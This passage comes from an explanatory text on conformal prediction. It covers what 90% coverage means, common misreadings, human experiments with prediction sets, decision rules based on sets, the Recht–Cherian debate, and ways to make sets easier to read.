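b = ∫₀¹ b(τ) dτ,

so an input that lowers the low quantiles and raises the high ones by the same amount has a mean coefficient of zero, however much it matters to someone worried about extremes. The location-scale model described earlier is a compromise with two numbers per input. If the noise in the rent example is normal, each square metre adds 10 euros to the centre and about 3.1 euros to the standard deviation.

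These advantages come from the linear formula and have little to do with the normal distribution. A mean-variance network is also parametric, but no one can interpret its thousands of weights individually.

Conformal calibration does not explain the base model. A model that relies on sensible inputs and one that exploits a coincidence in the data could have the same threshold. But calibration does not make a readable model harder to interpret. Conformal intervals around a linear regression do not change its coefficients, and CQR changes only the intercepts of linear quantile regressions. With a threshold of 20, for example, the upper line for rents becomes 320 + 14 × area.

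The free choice of score makes prediction sets harder to explain. In an earlier example, the same classifier gave the same leaf the set "oak, beech" with one score and "oak, beech, elm" with another. An explanation of why elm is in the set has to cover the score and the calibration data as well as the classifier. The blog post *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?* compares conformal prediction to spinning straw into gold in Rumpelstiltskin, because the guarantee holds whatever model one starts with.

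### What the 90% refers to

A correct parametric model gives a probability for the case at hand, such as a 3% chance that the next flood exceeds a wall. A good quantile regression does this at the levels it was fitted for, for example by estimating that about 10% of 50-square-metre flats cost more than 1,000 euros. The 90% coverage of a conformal method is an average over cases and calibration sets, and in general it does not apply to any one prediction set. For example, a method with 90% coverage can return an empty set, which has zero probability of containing the right label.

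This misreading is common even among people who work on conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says that a 95% prediction set containing two diseases, B and D, means the patient has one of them "with 95% probability".

Misreading average coverage as the chance that a particular set is right does the most harm when people treat a set with a single label as safe. Suppose half of all sets have one label and contain the correct one 82% of the time, while the other half have several labels and contain the correct one 98% of the time. Overall coverage meets its 90% target, but a clinic that skipped further tests whenever the set had one label would be wrong in 18% of those cases. Checking coverage by set size on held-out data can reveal such a gap. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues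 (2024) checked sets with a 95% target on 25,000 photographs. Coverage was 96.1% for sets with at most one label and between 94.6% and 97.8% for the larger sizes they list, so the misreading would have done little harm there.

Frequentist parametric intervals such as Fisher's can be misread in the same way as distribution-free ones, because their 90% is also the rate at which the procedure produces intervals that contain the outcome. Only a Bayesian interval can be read as having a 90% probability of containing the outcome, and only by someone who accepts the model and the prior.

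The coverage guarantee is an average over patients, although each patient's prediction set depends on their own data. A related mistake is to read it as a guarantee tailored to the individual. Jessica Hullman, in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, gives the example of a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that recommends conformal prediction as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty". Barber and colleagues showed that distribution-free methods can guarantee little beyond average coverage.

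Hullman also found papers that treat the nonconformity score as a measure of how unusual a patient is, as if it could detect a change in the population. The score measures how badly a label fits the model's prediction. If the model is confident about a patient unlike any in its training data, its top label gets a low score and the prediction set is small. She thinks some critics make the opposite mistake and dismiss every conformal method because the simplest one has only marginal coverage.

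People may also assume that all the labels in a set are equally likely. The classifier gave the leaf above a probability of 0.55 for oak and 0.30 for beech, but the set "oak, beech" does not show this difference. Intervals also do not show which of the values inside them are more likely. With normal noise and a correct model, about 65% of the outcomes inside a 90% interval lie in its middle half.

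### Noise or ignorance

In the earlier deep ensemble, the predicted variance of 118 consisted of 100 from noise and 18 from disagreement between the networks. If those figures are right, collecting more data of the same kind could reduce the variance by at most 15%, which is useful to know before paying for the data.

The gap between two fitted quantiles estimates only the noise. To find out how uncertain the endpoints are, one has to calculate standard errors or refit the model to resampled data. A conformal interval combines all sources of error in one width. The model that always predicted 70 when the true mean was 50 had intervals twice as wide as necessary, and the user could not have told from those intervals that a better model could halve them. Similarly, a set of six species may be large because the photograph is blurred or because the training data had few plants of that kind, and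 a better photograph would help only in the first case.

How a parametric method divides uncertainty between noise and ignorance depends on the model. If someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship, the estimated noise includes the curvature. If five networks share the same fault, the differences between their predictions will understate the ignorance.

### When the readable model is wrong

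Contrary to the usual complaint, Dewolf and colleagues argue that intervals without valid coverage are the ones that lack interpretability, because their "90%" does not match how often they contain the true value. A user who saw only the uncalibrated Monte Carlo dropout intervals in their benchmark could not have known how far coverage fell short of 90%.

The parameters and probabilities of a wrong model can mislead just as badly. The earlier outcome is never below 40 and has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, but a normal model with that mean and standard deviation gives it a 16% chance of falling below 40. Similarly, if an outcome is high at both ends of an input's range and low in the middle, a straight line may have a slope of zero, which would lead a reader to conclude that the input makes no difference.

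This is a good argument for checking coverage, but it does not make a conformal threshold informative about anything else. The argument is also limited because conformal intervals around that flat line would have 90% marginal coverage, yet the zero slope would still be misleading, perhaps more so because valid intervals make the whole analysis look trustworthy.

### Experiments with people

Early studies of whether people can use prediction sets were small or tested something else. A 2022 study had 15 participants per group, which was too few to detect a difference in accuracy, according to Zhang and colleagues. Another study compared people who could choose only from the prediction set with people who could choose any of 16 labels. When the model was well calibrated, those restricted to the set tended to do better, which suggests that people sometimes choose a label outside a set that contains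 the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 600 people online. Each labelled 16 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 possible labels, and earned 25 cents for every correct answer on top of a fixed $4. A quarter of the participants had no help. The others saw the model's top label with its probability, its top ten labels with theirs, or a conformal set with a 95% target, sorted by the model's confidence. Twelve of the 16 photographs had heavy artificial blur, frost or snow, so they were no longer exchangeable with the calibration images. The 80 photographs in the pool had these properties:

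| Photographs | Top label right | Right label in top ten | Right label in set | Average set size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, easy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 11 |
| Ordinary, hard | 45% | 95% | 90% | 30 |
| Corrupted, easy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17 |
| Corrupted, hard | 5% | 40% | 90% | 60 |

On ordinary photographs, people were less accurate with prediction sets than with the model's top labels. On corrupted photographs, they were slightly more accurate with sets, even though some sets had over 100 labels. Much of this is probably because the right answer was usually missing from the model's top ten labels (last row of the table). Participants did not seem to notice the benefit, as they offered to pay about as much to use sets again as to use the other displays.

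Hullman, who worked on the study, notes in a later post that the study did not test what happens when the stated coverage is badly wrong. Coverage stayed above 80% for the kinds of corruption the researchers tried, so violating the guarantee would have required hand-picking the photographs.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports more favourable results from a preregistered trial. Participants had to identify household objects shown for 0.22 seconds, label the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classify a name in a Wikipedia sentence. Each task had 10 or 20 possible labels. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three labels, and 50 saw a conformal set calibrated to the same coverage as the top three.

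| Task | Model alone | Average set size | Sets vs top three, p-value | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 0.0008 | 0.7 |

The effect size is the difference in mean accuracy divided by the standard deviation between participants, and values around 0.5 usually count as medium. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three. Sets did not consistently make people faster. On two of the three tasks, the model alone was more accurate than people with its help, so it would have been best to use those models without human input.

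Cresswell and colleagues attribute the gain both to the smaller sets and to the information in their size, and the trial can't separate the two. When they recalibrated the emotion sets so that the average size rose from 2.49 to 2.77, accuracy fell to 56.9%. For a given set size, people did about as well as before, but fewer of the sets had only one label. For objects the model often got wrong, such as batteries and buckets, people tended to do worse with the sets than without them.

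The two experiments may disagree less than they seem to. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, the conformal sets were shorter than the list of three they were compared with. On ordinary photographs in the other study, the conformal sets averaged about 20 labels, and the list of ten they were compared with contained the correct label slightly more often. Both results fit the idea that people do better with a short list that contains the answer.

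Neither experiment shows that people understand coverage. Participants in the trial chose an answer from the conformal set about as often as the stated coverage, for example 92% of the time for emotions. But they had read on the screen that there was "a 92% probability" that the answer was one of the labels shown, so they learned the misreading described above from the experiment.

The sets in these studies were also designed for coverage and size, without modeling the person who would use them. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) mentions more recent work in which a greedy algorithm built sets for human use, and people were more accurate with these than with standard conformal sets.

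### How to act on a set

Decision theory explains why it is so hard to say what the best use of a set would be. The standard advice is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss, which requires a probability for each outcome. A set does not supply these. Suppose a 90% set for a patient is "flu, pneumonia", meningitis is the only other possibility, and the harm from each action is as follows:

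| Action | Flu | Pneumonia | Meningitis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rest at home | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Antibiotics | 5 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Hospital | 30 | 30 | 50 |

If the probabilities are 97% for flu and 3% for pneumonia, rest is best, with an expected harm of 3. If they are 70% for flu and 30% for pneumonia, antibiotics are best, with an expected harm of 6.5. If they are 80% for flu, 15% for pneumonia and 5% for meningitis, hospital is best, with an expected harm of 31. All three cases are compatible with the set and with 90% coverage, so the set alone does not determine the best action. Calibrated probabilities would, but calibrating them for hundreds of possible labels takes an impractical amount of data.

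In practice, people use their own strategies to choose from a prediction set, and how useful the set is depends on the strategy. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two kinds of user who identify species from photographs. An expert verifier recognises the right label whenever it is in the set. A random guesser picks a label from the set at random, which matches the "uncertainty suppressing" decision maker in a 2025 analysis by Hullman and colleagues. If every set has two labels and coverage is 90%, the expert is right 90% of the time and the guesser 45%. With five labels and 98% coverage, the expert improves to 98% and the guesser drops to just under 20%.

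One reply is that sets suit a decision maker who wants protection against the worst case. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives the best decision rule for someone who knows only the coverage and wants the lowest expected loss under the least favourable distribution consistent with it. It also works out which sets are best for that rule. For a single case where the set C has a probability of at least 1 − α, the worst expected loss of an action a is

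(1 − α) × (largest loss of a within C) + α × (largest loss of a for any outcome).

For the patient above, this gives:

| Action | 90% set | The same set at 99% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rest at home | 190 | 109 |
| Antibiotics | 109 | 19.9 |
| Hospital | 32 | 30.2 |

The coverage level and the losses together determine an action. With 90% coverage, the cautious choice is to send the patient to hospital, because a one-in-ten chance of missing meningitis is too dangerous, but with 99% coverage it is to prescribe antibiotics.

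This caution can increase expected harm. If the true probabilities were 80% for flu, 19.9% for pneumonia and 0.1% for meningitis, the expected harm would be 7 for antibiotics and 30 for hospital. The calculation also assumes that the 90% applies to this patient, but under a marginal guarantee, the misses could be concentrated among the patients for whom a miss is most harmful.

### Recht's criticism and Cherian's answer

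Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has argued in a series of blog posts that conformal prediction's coverage guarantees are of little use for decisions. Hullman, in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, summarises his case. Recht argues that people want coverage for the input in front of them, but the guarantee holds only on average. He adds that acting on predictions tends to change the distribution, which breaks exchangeability. Where a bad decision can be corrected later, he thinks a point prediction is usually enough, because what matters is being able to respond if it is wrong. He also objects that researchers celebrate coverage and neglect interval width.

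John Cherian, a co-author of the work on conditional guarantees described earlier, replied in *On conformal prediction*. He splits the complaint about averages into two parts, one about averaging over new cases and the other about averaging over calibration sets, and addresses only the second.

Cherian concedes that, with 100 calibration errors and a 90% target, using n + 1 instead of n to set the threshold raises average coverage by only one percentage point, while coverage typically varies by three points from one calibration set to the next. In general, the correction is of order 1/n and the variation is of order 1/√n, so the correction hardly matters for large samples. He therefore suggests describing conformal prediction as a way to remove the bias from an estimated quantile. He argues that most of its practical value comes from choosing a good score and measuring errors on held-out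 data.

The correction matters most for extreme quantiles and small calibration sets. For a 99% target and 100 errors, the uncorrected threshold is the 99th smallest error, which misses 2.0% of outcomes on average. The conformal threshold is the largest error, which halves the average miss rate to 1.0%. For larger calibration sets, the earlier results by Vovk and Duchi on the set actually drawn answer this part of Recht's objection fairly well.

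The complaint about individual cases is more serious, and Cherian leaves it for another post, though he briefly questions whether people always want coverage for each input. If the input is a photograph and the outcome is the name of the object in it, the outcome may not be random once the photograph is fixed. Any given prediction set then either contains the right label or doesn't, and a figure such as 90% makes sense only as an average over photographs. This is a fair point about image labels, but it doesn't apply to a patient's survival time, which remains uncertain however much the doctor has measured.

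Hullman accepts most of Recht's objections but not his conclusion that point predictions are nearly good enough. A prediction set may remind a hurried doctor of a diagnosis that a single label would not. In a comment on her post, the statistician Andrew Gelman objects that some decisions allow no second chance. He gives the example of a candidate whose predicted vote share is 49%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The point prediction is a defeat, but under a normal distribution the candidate has a 37% chance of winning.

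### Making sets easier to read

A graded set shows several coverage levels at once, such as the 50%, 90% and 95% intervals calculated earlier from the same 19 errors. Someone who sees all three is less likely to think that every value inside is equally plausible. The p-values provide similar grading for labels. With the earlier values of 0.30 for oak, 0.15 for beech and 0.05 for elm and birch, oak belongs to every set with a coverage level above 70%, beech to those above 85%, and elm and birch to those above 95%. Conformal predictive distributions show every level for numerical outcomes. However, the guarantee applies only to a level chosen in advance, so it no longer holds if a user looks at all the sets and then picks the level that gives a convenient answer.

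Long prediction sets are tiring to read, but shortening them can remove the right label. In the table of ImageNet photographs, the full sets contained the right label for 90% of the hard corrupted images. Showing only the first ten labels would have reduced this to at most 40%.

A gentler method builds the limit into the score. Both experiments used regularised adaptive prediction sets, which start from the cumulative-probability score described earlier and add a penalty for every place a label ranks below a chosen position. In two of their three tasks, Cresswell and colleagues used a penalty of 0.5 for each place below fifth. This adds 0.5 to the sixth label's score and 1 to the seventh's, on a scale that otherwise ends at 1, so labels ranked below fifth rarely enter a set. The calibration scores include the same penalty, so marginal coverage is still at least 1 − α, but more of the misses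 are cases where the model ranks the right label very low.

When a model predicts several outcomes at once, such as a patient's blood pressure and heart rate, the shape of the prediction set also affects how easy it is to interpret. A box is the easiest to read because it consists of one range per outcome. Conformal prediction can calibrate the box by dividing each outcome's error by its typical size and using the largest result as the score. The box then contains all the outcomes together with probability at least 1 − α. Using the overall length of the error vector instead gives a disc or a ball, which is more compact. If the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the box for ten outcomes and a 90% target has 4.6 times the volume of the ball. But most users want a range for each outcome, and the box gives narrower ranges, ±2.56 compared with ±4.00 for the ball.
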